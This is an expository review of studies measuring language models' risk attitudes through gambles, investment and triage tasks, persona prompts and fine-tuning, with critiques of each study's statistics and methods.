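When a model gives nearly the same answer every time it plays a game, one explanation is that training has given it a characteristic level of caution. Models learn first from huge amounts of text, much of it about people weighing risks, and then from examples and ratings that favour some kinds of answer over others. Each company chooses its own training data, so its models could easily end up more or less cautious than a competitor's. The trained weights stay fixed from one conversation to the next. If this view is right, a risk score describes a model much as a personality score describes a person, and a model's score in one task should partly predict its choices in another.

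If models have stable risk attitudes, a model should give similar answers on a retest and, unlike most people, keep the same rank in risk-taking from one task to the next.

### Separating perceived risk from choice

The fullest case for the view is *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (July 2026), in which Bowen Sun and colleagues gave three tasks to six models and 100 people. In the drone task, a hidden wind pushes a drone along its row of a grid, and hitting a wall drains its battery. In the triage task, the player watches a simulated patient's vital signs change over up to 12 updates and assigns an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (not urgent). In the investment task, the player reads 60 steps of price history for three assets and divides money among them. Putting a larger share in the most volatile asset counts as bolder.

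Players also rated the danger from 0 to 100, which let the researchers compare choices at the same level of perceived risk. Suppose two models both give a patient urgency level 3, but one rated the patient's risk at 30 and the other at 70. The first is being careful, while the second is accepting a good deal of danger. Without the ratings, their choices would look identical, as can happen in the balloon game.

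Some of the ratings are better evidence than others of what a model believed when it chose. In the triage and investment tasks, the model gave its rating along with its decision. In the drone task, Sun and colleagues analysed a rating that the model gave after the flight, once it had read a log of its moves and collisions. (They used the estimates it gave during the flight only to measure its guess about the wind.) A model that flew recklessly and hit several walls might rate the grid as dangerous because of its own crashes. It would then seem to have accepted more danger than it saw while flying.

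The researchers sorted every decision into five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). The urgency levels already had this form, and a clustering algorithm grouped the flights and portfolios. For each model and task, they then fitted an ordered logistic regression, a standard method for outcomes that have an order but no natural unit:

ln( P(category ≤ k) / P(category > k) ) = θ_k − βx, for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

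Here x is the danger rating divided by 100, and the four θ values set the boundaries between categories. The slope β, the model's risk sensitivity, was negative, so higher ratings went with more cautious decisions. The researchers used the fitted equation to calculate the average category at each rating, and took the area under that curve as the model's risk attitude. Because x runs from 0 to 1, this area equals the average category across all possible ratings and lies between 1 and 5. For example, if β = −6 and the θ values are −6, −4, −2 and 0, the average category falls from 3.9 at a rating of 20 to 3.0 at 50 and 2.1 at 80, and the risk attitude is 3.0.

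This method assumes that all models use the rating scale in the same way. If a second model made exactly the same choices but rated everything 20 points higher, its curve would shift to the right and its attitude would rise from 3.0 to about 3.5, making it look more aggressive. If it rated that way in every task, it would look consistently more aggressive. The regression therefore removes differences in how dangerous a situation seems to a model only if a rating of 60 means the same thing for every model.

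### The same task again, and different tasks

To check for noise, Sun and colleagues ran each model 30 times under each of three fixed conditions (low, moderate and high risk) and cleared its memory between runs. They then ran 100 trials per task with randomly varied conditions to estimate the models' risk attitudes. The table gives the repeat-trial results, averaged over the three tasks, and each model's rank from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (6). "Spread" is the standard deviation of the danger ratings as a percentage of their mean. "Same category" is the share of decisions that fell in the model's most common category for similar danger ratings.

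| Model | Spread | Same category | Drone rank | Triage rank | Investment rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2% | 99.7% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.0% | 95.3% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.0% | 88.0% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 20.2% | 96.3% | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 87.7% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 16.1% | 80.3% | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the models gave similar answers when a task was repeated, and Sonnet 4.5 was almost perfectly predictable. Grok 4 was the least consistent, with only 66% of its triage decisions in the usual category. Qwen3 Max's ratings in the drone task varied by 52% under identical conditions, but similar ratings nearly always went with the same decision. These results give the view some support, but a model could be consistent in this way and still change its choices when someone rewords the question.

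The models' ranking by risk-taking is identical in the triage and investment tasks (Kendall's tau of 1.00, p = 0.003). The drone ranking correlates with each of them at only 0.33, which is not significant (p = 0.469). Kendall's tau compares every pair of models, and ten of the fifteen pairs are in the same order in all three tasks. The other five all involve Grok 4, which took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the other two.

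Sun and colleagues treat Grok 4 as an exception. Without it, the other five models have the same order in all three tasks, and Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings, is 1.00 (p = 0.017). With all six, the published ranks give a W of 0.62 and a p-value of about 0.10. Removing the model that disagrees is bound to improve the agreement, but it doesn't account for all of it. If the drone order were random, there would be only a 3.6% chance (26 in 720) that removing a single model could make it match the order shared by the other two tasks. So the models probably do differ in some consistent way across the tasks, even if that is partly a tendency to rate danger high or low.

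Six models are too few to support a much stronger conclusion. With six models, tau has to reach 0.87 to be significant at the 5% level, which allows only one pair of models to be out of order, so a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with either a moderate link or no link. One exception among six models is also compatible with a true exception rate from under 1% to over 60%. Someone who has measured a seventh model's caution in triage therefore can't be at all sure that it will be equally cautious when flying a drone.

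The drone score may also be a poor measure of risk attitude. It compares how often the model moves up or down with how often it moves towards the goal while the wind is blowing, and counts more vertical moves as more cautious. But the wind acts along the row, so moving up or down does not correct for it. Vertical moves mostly take the drone around walls, and a model might make many of them because it plans routes badly. Grok 4's reversal may therefore not be evidence against a stable risk attitude, but the other five models' agreement in that task is also harder to interpret.

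A model's risk sensitivity, meaning how sharply its decisions changed with its danger ratings, did not reliably carry over from one task to another. Sun and colleagues therefore claim only that a model's overall level of caution is stable, while its risk sensitivity depends partly on the task.

### Fifty models and higher stakes

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) used a much larger sample in *AI as Decision-Maker*, giving 50 models five short tasks, 100 times each. In one, the model said whether it was risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-loving, and in another it rated its willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the third, it was given 10 dollars and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the bet and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the amount bet. In the fourth, it chose among six coin flips, from a sure 28 to an even chance of 2 or 70. In the last, it divided money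 between a stock index fund and a government bond.

In the betting task, some models bet everything and others bet nothing. Ouyang and colleagues multiplied the stakes by 10 and by 100 to test whether the models kept the same ranking. They measured this with R², the share of the variation in the new ranking that the original ranking explains.

| Task | R² at 10 times the stakes | R² at 100 times the stakes |
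|---|---|---|
| Index fund or bond | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Bet out of an endowment | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Six coin flips | 0.64 | 0.45 |

A model's rank clearly carries over to higher stakes, though the rankings change considerably in two of the tasks. The fund task's better figures may be due to its answer format. The model gave a score from 0 to 10 whatever the stakes, so it could repeat the same number, whereas in the betting task it had to name a new sum of money. The change to the question was small in both tasks.

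The evidence on consistency between the tasks is less direct. The researchers used the models' answers to the first question to predict their behaviour in the other four tasks. Models that more often called themselves risk-loving took more risk in some tasks, and models that more often called themselves risk-averse took less in others. At least one of these two links was significant in every task. But with 50 models, a link can be significant even if many models change rank from one task to the next, so this doesn't establish that the models keep the same order across tasks, as five of the six models did in the drone, triage and investment tasks.

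### Reading a risk attitude from the model's own scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated risk attitudes more exactly. They asked twelve models to choose between two portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and to answer immediately with a single letter. A model uses an equation to convert raw scores, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. The researchers proved that picking a token with these probabilities is equivalent to adding a particular kind of random noise to each score and taking the highest total. Economists have used the same equation to model people's choices since the 1970s, with each option's utility in place of its score. Researchers can read the scores directly in an open model, whereas they have to infer people's utilities from their choices.

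They assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, has the value

V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ².

The gap between the scores for the two letters is then κ times the difference in V. Here β measures risk aversion (it is unrelated to the β in the regression above), and κ measures how strongly the scores respond to a difference in V. For seven open models, Buchanan and Foster estimated β and κ by regressing the score gaps on the differences in return and in R across 680 pairs of portfolios. For five proprietary models, whose scores they could not see, they asked about each of 400 pairs repeatedly and fitted the same equation to the choices. They showed every pair in both orders to correct for any preference for the first option.

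β was positive for all twelve models, so all were risk-averse, but it ranged from about 0.003 for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3, a small model from Mistral. Take a choice between a portfolio that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15% and one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. R is 261 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so a chooser is indifferent if β is 4/739, or 0.0054. The smaller Qwen 3 model favours the riskier portfolio and Ministral 3 the safer one. Neither does so firmly. With the estimated values of κ, the Qwen model would pick the riskier portfolio 63% of the time and Ministral 39%. A single answer from either would therefore reveal little about its attitude.

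The researchers also checked whether the choices were consistent enough to count as preferences. Every model favoured a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk. Their preferences were rarely circular, although Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent in only 86% of the relevant sets of three portfolios. But when the same portfolio was offered as both A and B, most models strongly favoured one letter. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than the other two also changed the relative odds of choosing each of them. Buchanan and Foster conclude that a model's ranking of portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not, which matters most when two options are close in value.

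Attitudes varied almost as much within one company as between companies, so if models do have characteristic levels of caution, each version has its own. β was 0.008 for Google's Gemma 2 but 0.004 for Gemma 4, 0.009 for the small Llama 3.1 but 0.005 for the large one, and 0.007 for GPT-4o but 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. Ouyang and colleagues also found large differences within model families, and they warn that an unannounced update could disrupt a system that a firm had tuned to the old model's risk attitude.

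None of the twelve models reasoned before answering. Buchanan and Foster deliberately measured the models' default risk attitudes, and they leave open whether these would persist if the models reasoned at length first. This is a considerable limitation, because many people now use models that write out pages of reasoning before answering.

### Alignment training and caution

If risk attitudes come from training, changing the training should change them. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers intend, affects risk attitudes. Models that scored better on a public ranking of model safety tended to be more risk-averse, but the link was weak, with an R² of about 0.09 for the willingness question. To test for a causal effect, the researchers fine-tuned five models, which means they trained them further, on 178 examples. These contrasted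 good and bad replies to users and covered harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty.

The effect was largest in Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had the weakest alignment to begin with. Its share of correct answers on test questions rose from 56% to 100% for harmlessness, from 50% to 95% for helpfulness and from 47% to 100% for honesty. Its willingness to take risks fell in every task.

| Measure | Before | After |
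|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 |
| Bet out of 10 dollars | 5.65 | 1.05 |
| Bet out of 100 dollars | 58.75 | 0 |
| Coin flip chosen, 1 (sure amount) to 6 (widest) | 4.05 | 2 |
| Share in the index fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 |

Before fine-tuning, Mistral described itself as risk-loving slightly more often than risk-averse. Afterwards it always said it was risk-averse. Training on the harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty examples alone had the same effect on this answer. The helpfulness and honesty examples do not contain the word "risk", so the model can't simply have picked up a warning about risk from them.

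Across the five models, a rise of ten percentage points in the ethics score went with a fall of 2% to 8% in risk appetite, depending on the task. The regression uses 500 trials per model but only five different changes in ethics score, one for each model. GPT-4o already answered over 90% of the ethics questions correctly and barely changed in ethics score or risk appetite, while Mistral changed a great deal in both, so the slope depends heavily on Mistral. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is a rough estimate at best.

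It is also unclear whether the ethical content of the training caused the change. Ouyang and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model only with its original, so a model fine-tuned on 178 cooking questions might have changed too. Mistral's score on a sentiment recognition test dropped from 70% to 17%, which suggests that the training altered much more than its risk preferences. The other four models showed no such drop.

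The betting task is also ambiguous. If a win pays two and a half times the bet on top of the bet itself, each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral player bets everything. If the payout includes the original bet, each dollar bet loses 17.5 cents on average, and that player bets nothing. A model whose bets fall to zero may have become more cautious, or it may have started to interpret the payout as including the original bet.

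Ouyang and colleagues' most striking evidence for a lasting attitude comes from tests in which they told the models how to treat risk. The original Mistral bet 8.16, 7.16 and 1.78 dollars out of 10 when told to be risk-loving, risk-neutral and risk-averse, respectively. The version trained on all the examples bet nothing under any of the three instructions. The researchers take this as a bias towards caution that instructions cannot easily override. But the version trained only on harmlessness followed the instructions more closely than the original, betting 9.00, 4.39 and 0.10 dollars. It seems just as likely that the full training made the model worse at following this kind of instruction, which would also explain the zero bets.

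The same question arises in a more practical test. Ouyang and colleagues had Mistral read earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors, and predict whether each company would raise or cut its capital spending. Scores ran from −1 for a large cut to 1 for a large increase. The average fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.001 for the fully trained one, whose forecasts were also no longer statistically significant predictors of actual spending. The researchers interpret this as excessive caution. However, a reply that the text contained no relevant information also scored zero, so the average would fall even if the model had only become more likely to give that reply.

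### Base models, tuned models and preferences that training installs

In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) compared models at different stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text, and instruction tuning teaches it to answer requests. Two base models, their instruction-tuned versions, a mathematics model and a reasoning model made a long series of choices between two lotteries. The researchers fitted many kinds of utility function, including constant relative risk aversion and prospect theory, to each model's choices, and measured how well the best one predicted choices they had held back.

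| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 93.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 82.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 60.1% |

Instruction tuning made the choices of both models more regular, as we would expect on this view if a definite risk attitude forms during that stage of training. The reasoning model's choices were hardly more predictable than a coin flip, so any risk coefficient fitted to them would mean very little. Wang and colleagues rightly criticise earlier work for interpreting such coefficients without first checking that the utility function fits. They describe some of their models as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training.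 But they compare the instruction-tuned models with models specialised in mathematics and reasoning, so we can't tell from the low figures for the specialised models what RLHF by itself does to risk preference.

On a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, all six models scored in the average range. The instruction-tuned versions scored lower than their base models, by about 2 points for Llama and 4 for Qwen. This is consistent with the idea that later training makes models more cautious, but two pairs of small models are weak evidence for it.

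Wang and colleagues then tried to give the models new risk preferences. They chose a target, such as constant relative risk aversion with r = 1 (cautious) or r = −5 (strongly risk-seeking), and calculated which lottery an agent with that utility function would choose. Telling the models to be bold or cautious moved their questionnaire scores in the right direction but could not set an exact level. Including up to 40 of the target agent's choices in the prompt as examples did not help.

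Fine-tuning worked much better. With direct preference optimisation, which makes the desired answer more likely relative to the rejected one, the models matched the target on 85% to 98% of new lotteries. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the desired answer, was less reliable, at 58% to 97%. The preferences also largely held when the models chose among four lotteries instead of two. Those trained by preference optimisation still made the target's choice 71% to 94% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

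Buchanan and Foster did something similar with the small Llama 3.1, whose original β was 0.009. They trained one copy towards a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk-neutral, and another towards 0.0045. On portfolios outside the training set, they measured βs of 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors both fall just outside. Unlike the original model, both copies also treated identical portfolios almost equally.

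These experiments show that a model's weights can hold a definite risk preference that doesn't have to be repeated in the prompt. But the researchers trained directly on thousands of risky choices or on the exact scores they wanted, which companies have no obvious reason to do, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training creates such a preference.

A better test of whether an installed preference is a general attitude is how far it extends to other kinds of risk. Wang and colleagues gave their retrained models DOSPERT, the questionnaire that covers five areas of life. The model trained to be most risk-seeking reported the greatest willingness to take financial risks, and it also rated risky activities as less dangerous than the other models did. Training on lottery choices alone had apparently changed its stated beliefs about risk as well as its willingness to accept it. In the other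 four areas, its willingness to take risks differed much less from that of the other models, and so the preference for financial risk carried over only a little.

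## The view that the scores are produced by the prompt

A model's weights stay fixed between conversations, but it makes choices only in response to a prompt. The prompt describes the gamble, sets the form of the answer and often gives the model a character to play. On this view, a risk score describes the model and the prompt together, and a different prompt might have produced a different score. For example, the extreme scores in the balloon game may have resulted from one-token answers and a temperature of zero.

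The argument assumes that anyone with a preference about a gamble should choose the same way whenever the odds and payoffs are the same, however the prompt is worded. If a model chooses differently under two wordings, at most one of its answers can reflect its preference, and the researcher can't tell which. This is a particular problem when comparing models. Suppose two models have certainty equivalents of 7 and 9 for a 50% chance of 20 tokens, and rewording the question moves each by up to 3. A new wording could then reverse their order, so it would make little sense to call either model more cautious.

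### Fitting prospect theory to lottery lists

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, tested this requirement by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". (They are a different team from Wang, Li and Chen, who retrained models on lottery choices.) They first measured the models' choices with ordinary numbers, using 35 pairs of lotteries from an experiment by Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010). In each pair, option K is the safer lottery and option U the riskier.

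| Series | Pairs | Option K | Option U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 30% chance of 40, otherwise 10 | 10% chance of 68 to 1,700, otherwise 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 90% chance of 40, otherwise 30 | 70% chance of 54 to 130, otherwise 5 |
| 3 | 7 | Even chance of winning 1 to 25 or losing 4 to 8 | Even chance of winning 30 or losing 11 to 21 |

In the first series, K has an expected value of 19, so a risk-neutral player switches to U when U's top prize reaches 150, which brings U's expected value to 19.5.

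The researchers used Tversky and Kahneman's formulas with three parameters: one exponent σ for both gains and losses, a multiplier λ for losses, and γ for probability weighting. A lower σ means more risk aversion for gains, a λ above 1 means loss aversion, and a γ below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight. The difference in utility between the options then sets the chance of choosing K:

P(K) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(K) − u(U))).

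Each model faced every pair 256 times in random order, which gave 8,960 choices. The researchers then looked for the parameter values that made those choices most likely.

This equation has no separate parameter for how erratically a model chooses, such as Buchanan and Foster's κ. In the pair where U offers a 10% chance of 300, U is worth 34.5 on average and K is worth 19, so with σ and γ both at 1 the equation puts the probability of choosing K at about one in five million. If a risk-neutral model picked K by mistake one time in ten, the equation could fit those choices only by shrinking the gap in utility, usually with a lower σ, and the model would look risk-averse. Some of the changes in σ below may therefore be changes in noise.

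Wang, Lin and colleagues trusted a fit only if its predicted share of K choices was within 20 percentage points of the observed share on average and its McFadden's R² was at least 0.10. McFadden's R² is zero for a fit no better than coin flipping. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B met neither condition. Five other models met both, but not always with sensible parameters. GPT-5-Mini had a λ of 4.0, which seems to be the upper limit of the search, and a γ of 2.9, which gives a 10% chance a weight of about 0.1%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions were only 5 points off but R² was 0.12, as we would expect from a model close to flipping a coin.

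The models that passed had σ values between 0.43 and 0.60, compared with 0.67 for people. A lower σ means stronger risk aversion, so these models were more risk-averse than people, although the researchers describe them as slightly less so. Their broader conclusion, that prospect theory describes some models' choices and not others', follows from the results.

### Words in place of numbers

Wang, Lin and colleagues next measured what percentage each word stood for in each model's choices. They had the models choose between a stated chance of winning $100, from 5% to 95%, and an option described only in words, such as "likely to win $100". They took the percentage at which a model chose each option half the time as the word's meaning for that model. The table gives some of these percentages, with the values that an earlier study found for people.

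| Expression | People | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-5-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95 | 88 | 83 | 98 | 98 |
| Likely | 80 | 42 | 5 | 65 | 50 |
| Possible | 60 | 36 | 5 | 55 | 4 |
| Unlikely | 25 | 33 | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Highly unlikely | 10 | 33 | 19 | 3 | 3 |

The researchers report that the models largely agree on how the expressions rank. That holds for the strongest models, but Qwen2.5-7B valued "unlikely" four times as highly as "likely", and Llama barely distinguished "possible" from "highly unlikely". The figures may also mix the meanings of the expressions with attitudes to unknown odds. A player who dislikes unknown odds could prefer a known 5% chance to a "possible" win while believing that "possible" means about 60%.

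Wang, Lin and colleagues then tested five open models on the original lotteries with words in place of some of the probabilities. For each model, they picked pairs of expressions whose values, scaled to add up to 100%, were close to the original probabilities. In round 1 they replaced the numbers in option K in the first two series, and in round 2 they replaced them in all three. In round 3 they replaced only the numbers in option U, and in round 4 they replaced the numbers in both options. Each cell below gives the estimate with numbers, then the range over the four rounds with words. The last column gives the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of 20, calculated from σ and γ.

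| Model | σ | λ | γ | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60; 0.56–0.65 | 1.21; 0.95–2.01 | 0.87; 0.61–0.81 | 6.1; 5.3–5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59; 0.46–0.61 | 0.01; 0.01 | 0.75; 0.75–1.48 | 5.6; 4.5–5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50; 0.41–0.59 | 1.91; 1.92–2.85 | 0.90; 0.93–1.74 | 5.0; 3.7–4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53; 0.38–0.57 | 0.57; 0.01–2.26 | 0.58; 0.54–1.41 | 3.7; 2.6–3.9 |
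| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43; 0.01–0.34 | 0.01; 4.00 | 3.65; 0.99–1.16 | 0.2; 0–2.7 |

For most models, σ changed fairly little, while loss aversion and probability weighting changed much more. The largest model's estimates changed least. Qwen2.5-7B has no usable estimates. In round 3, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its γ ran from 0.01 to 3.5.

By the researchers' own two criteria, however, prospect theory fits in only 10 of the 25 combinations of model and condition, and it fits no model in all five conditions. A change in a parameter means little if the equation describes the choices badly before or after it. Only Qwen2.5-32B (rounds 1 and 2) and Mistral (rounds 2 and 4) meet the criteria with numbers and also in some of the rounds with words. Qwen's certainty equivalent falls only slightly in those rounds, from 6.1 to about 5.5. In round 4, Mistral still values a 50% chance of 20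 at 3.7, but its certainty equivalent for a 10% chance of 100 falls from 4.5 to 0.1. Both gambles have an expected value of 10, so the words seem to have changed how Mistral treats long shots but not even chances.

But the words may have changed the probabilities that the models assigned to the outcomes. For Mistral, the closest pair the researchers found to 10% and 90% was "highly unlikely" and "almost certain", which scales to 22% and 78% by the model's own values. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10%, although the model had treated that expression as 46%. The new fits used the scaled values, so if Mistral treated "highly unlikely" as 10% in a lottery instead of 22%, the fit would show neglect of small probabilities when only the assigned probability had changed, not the model's risk preference. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-14B's expressions matched the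 original odds closely (11% and 32%) and its γ still rose from 0.90 to 1.74.

The instability in loss aversion comes at least partly from how it is estimated. In round 1 the questions about losses were the same as before, yet Mistral's λ fell from 0.57 to 0.01, with confidence intervals far apart. Those intervals are narrow because the researchers simulated new choices from the fitted equation, which assumes that the equation is right. They had no human comparison and do not claim that these effects are unique to language models.

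### If the models may reason

Wang, Lin and colleagues told the five open models not to reason and to reply with only a label, to prevent them from calculating expected values. They point out that human experiments of this kind also ask for quick, intuitive answers. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash were allowed to reason but not to calculate expected value, and the paper gives no prospect-theory estimates for these two with words. The results therefore show that wording affects the immediate answers of fairly small models, but not whether it also affects the answers of models that may reason freely.

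The ban also makes the test strange, because a model that can't use expected value has to use some other rule, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is better. That option is K in all 35 pairs, so this rule would produce extreme estimates like GPT-5-Mini's.

A model that reasons freely could ignore differences in wording by calculating what each option is worth. If the probabilities are given in words, though, it would first have to guess a number for "likely", and its choice would depend on that guess. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, compared risky choices across 20 models and found that reasoning models chose differently from conversational ones, so results from one kind may not apply to the other. Tests from 2026 that reworded and reordered choices for newer models are more informative about current systems.

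### Giving a model a personality

Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, changed the character the model played instead of the gamble. They used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In people, openness is associated with more risk-taking for gains and less for losses. They tested whether a model told to be open would show the same pattern.

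*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* asked the model for the smallest sure amount it would accept instead of each of 56 gambles, or the largest sure loss it would accept if the gamble's expected value was negative. In the March 2025 preprint, the prompt invites the model to think step by step and give a reason before its answer. With this prompt and no assigned personality, GPT-4o's answers were very close to expected value. It priced a 5% chance of $100 at $5 and a 50% chance at $50, whereas the median answers from students in Tversky and Kahneman's study were $14 and $36.

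The researchers set a trait by describing the model with a list of adjectives, from "extremely" unimaginative, uncreative and so on at level 1 to "extremely" imaginative and creative at level 9. They then fitted prospect theory to the sure amounts. In the table, α is the exponent for gains and β is the exponent for losses. A positive correlation for α means that higher openness went with more risk-taking for gains, while a positive correlation for β means that it went with less risk-taking for losses. The pattern found in people would therefore give two positive correlations. Asterisks mark correlations significant at the 5% level or better.

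| Model | Openness and α | Openness and β |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52* | 0.44* |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.41* | 0.46* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | −0.34* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.06 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.33* | −0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.51* | −0.32* |

Only two of the seven models reproduced the human pattern, and Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed it for both gains and losses. In GPT-4 Turbo, the estimates rose with openness within levels 1 to 3 and within levels 5 to 9, but not between the two groups. The researchers used opposite adjectives in the two groups, so GPT-4 Turbo seems to have reacted to particular words rather than to the trait those words were meant to describe. The other four traits had no significant effect on α or β in GPT-4o.

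GPT-4o's human-like result may reflect the competence of the person it was prompted to play more than that person's attitude to risk. The adjectives for low openness include "unintelligent" and "unanalytical", and those for high openness include "intelligent" and "analytical". A model playing an extremely unintelligent person might price gambles badly, and one playing an extremely intelligent person might price them at expected value, which means an α and β of 1. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation, since Hartley and colleagues could not make it risk-seeking for gains or risk-averse for losses at any level of openness. Claude 3 Sonnet's results are harder to explain this way, because the prompt moved it to both sides of expected value for gains, from risk-averse at low openness to risk-seeking at high openness.

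The study also found that GPT-4o's answers depended on the question format. Hartley and colleagues tried the method Ross and colleagues used in 2024, which measures certainty equivalents by having a model accept or reject each sure amount on a list. For gambles with losses, GPT-4o's certainty equivalents scattered over positive and negative amounts. Adding a personality often made the model accept every amount or reject them all. When Hartley and colleagues asked for the amount directly, its answers clustered near the expected value.

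### Choices that suit a persona

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced the Risk Disparity Score in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*. The score measures whether a model's answers show the level of risk aversion or risk-seeking that suits its assigned persona. The researchers found that models made reasonable choices for their personas in simple situations but did worse in more complex economic decisions.

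The preprint of the same work, by Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), shows this fall in detail but does not include the score. Its 400 personas are short biographies written by a language model, split evenly between men and women aged 20 to 60. One describes Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and is interested in day trading. For each persona, two small open models, Llama3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, first said whether the person was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They then divided 10 dollars between a stock index fund and a government bond as that person. Finally, they compared gambles with lists of sure amounts, and the researchers used these answers to estimate prospect-theory parameters, including the exponent for gains, α.

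| Personas | Called risk-averse (Llama, OLMo) | Dollars in stocks (Llama, OLMo) | α (Llama, OLMo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 24.5%, 16% | 6.33, 7.13 | 1.218, 1.005 |
| Women | 94.5%, 90% | 5.11, 6.50 | 1.219, 1.005 |
| Aged 20 to 30 | 54%, 49% | 6.51, 6.97 | 1.222, 1.005 |
| Aged 50 to 60 | 72%, 65% | 4.31, 6.40 | 1.215, 1.005 |

The persona had a very large effect on the label, a modest one on the investment and almost none on α. The researchers count the first two results as successes because women and older people are, on average, more risk-averse in human studies. But nearly every woman received the risk-averse label, which looks more like a stereotype than a realistic population. In one of the balloon experiments with typed answers, the averages for women and men were only six pumps apart, too small a gap to sort individuals this cleanly. The biographies may also have contributed, since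 the model that wrote them could have given men bolder jobs and hobbies.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models cannot factor age and sex into a complex economic decision, but the cause may be the test itself. It used the accept-or-reject format that had failed with personas in GPT-4o. The prompt also stated the gamble's expected value, and a model that only compared each sure amount with that figure would get an α close to 1, as OLMo did.

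The formula printed in the preprint is another possible cause. It compares the sure amount in dollars with the gamble's utility, leaving out the step that converts utility back into dollars. For example, a gamble with a 30% chance of 200 dollars and a 70% chance of 100 dollars is worth 130 dollars on average. A persona that would accept 104 dollars instead is extremely cautious, since that is close to the worst outcome, but the formula gives it an α of about 0.95 (with undistorted probabilities). Large differences in caution would therefore hardly show in α.

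The researchers also tried to improve the match with direct preference optimisation. In the preprint, they trained the models to prefer statements that suited each persona, such as a liking for risky bets, over statements that did not. They took the "right" attitude for each persona from the models' own labels in the first task, so this training teaches a model to apply its initial judgement of a persona more widely. In the published version, Liu and colleagues report an improvement in the parameters that concern losses.

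### Changes that should not matter

Supporters of stable risk attitudes can reply that a model can follow an instruction about risk and still have a stable attitude of its own. If a client tells a broker to invest boldly, the next trade reflects the client's wishes and is little evidence of the broker's own taste for risk. Even with a stable preference, choices should change when the odds, the payoffs or the person being served change. A change in choice counts against a preference only if it happens when someone reorders the options, swaps the labels, translates the question or states the same odds in another form.

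Most of the persona evidence does not support the view that the prompt produces the scores, because asking what a cautious 55-year-old would do is different from asking what the model would do. Under the Risk Disparity Score, a model that always shows the same attitude even counts as failing. The same reply applies to the evidence that models bet more when told to be risk-loving.

Whether a detail in the prompt should affect a model's answer also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues want a persona's sex to affect the answers. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025), which had models rate investors' risk appetite, says sex and country should not affect the rating, and criticises GPT-4o for giving higher risk scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles. Both results concern judgements about other people, so neither shows whether a model has a risk preference of its own.

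The persona studies do support a weaker claim, that a score measured without a company's hidden instructions may not apply once they are in the prompt. The effect is hard to predict, because the same adjectives made GPT-4o take more risk for gains and Gemini 1.5 Flash take less. A company that tells its model to be creative may unintentionally change how the model handles risk.

Some findings still support this view after the distinction is made. The letter on an option swayed most of the models Buchanan and Foster tested, and the order of the options affected Claude Opus 5.5's refusals, though neither should matter. GPT-4o's answers about losses depended on whether it had to judge a list or name an amount. This looks more like a misread question than a change of attitude, but the score was wrong either way. Format also affects people, as the balloon game with typed answers showed.

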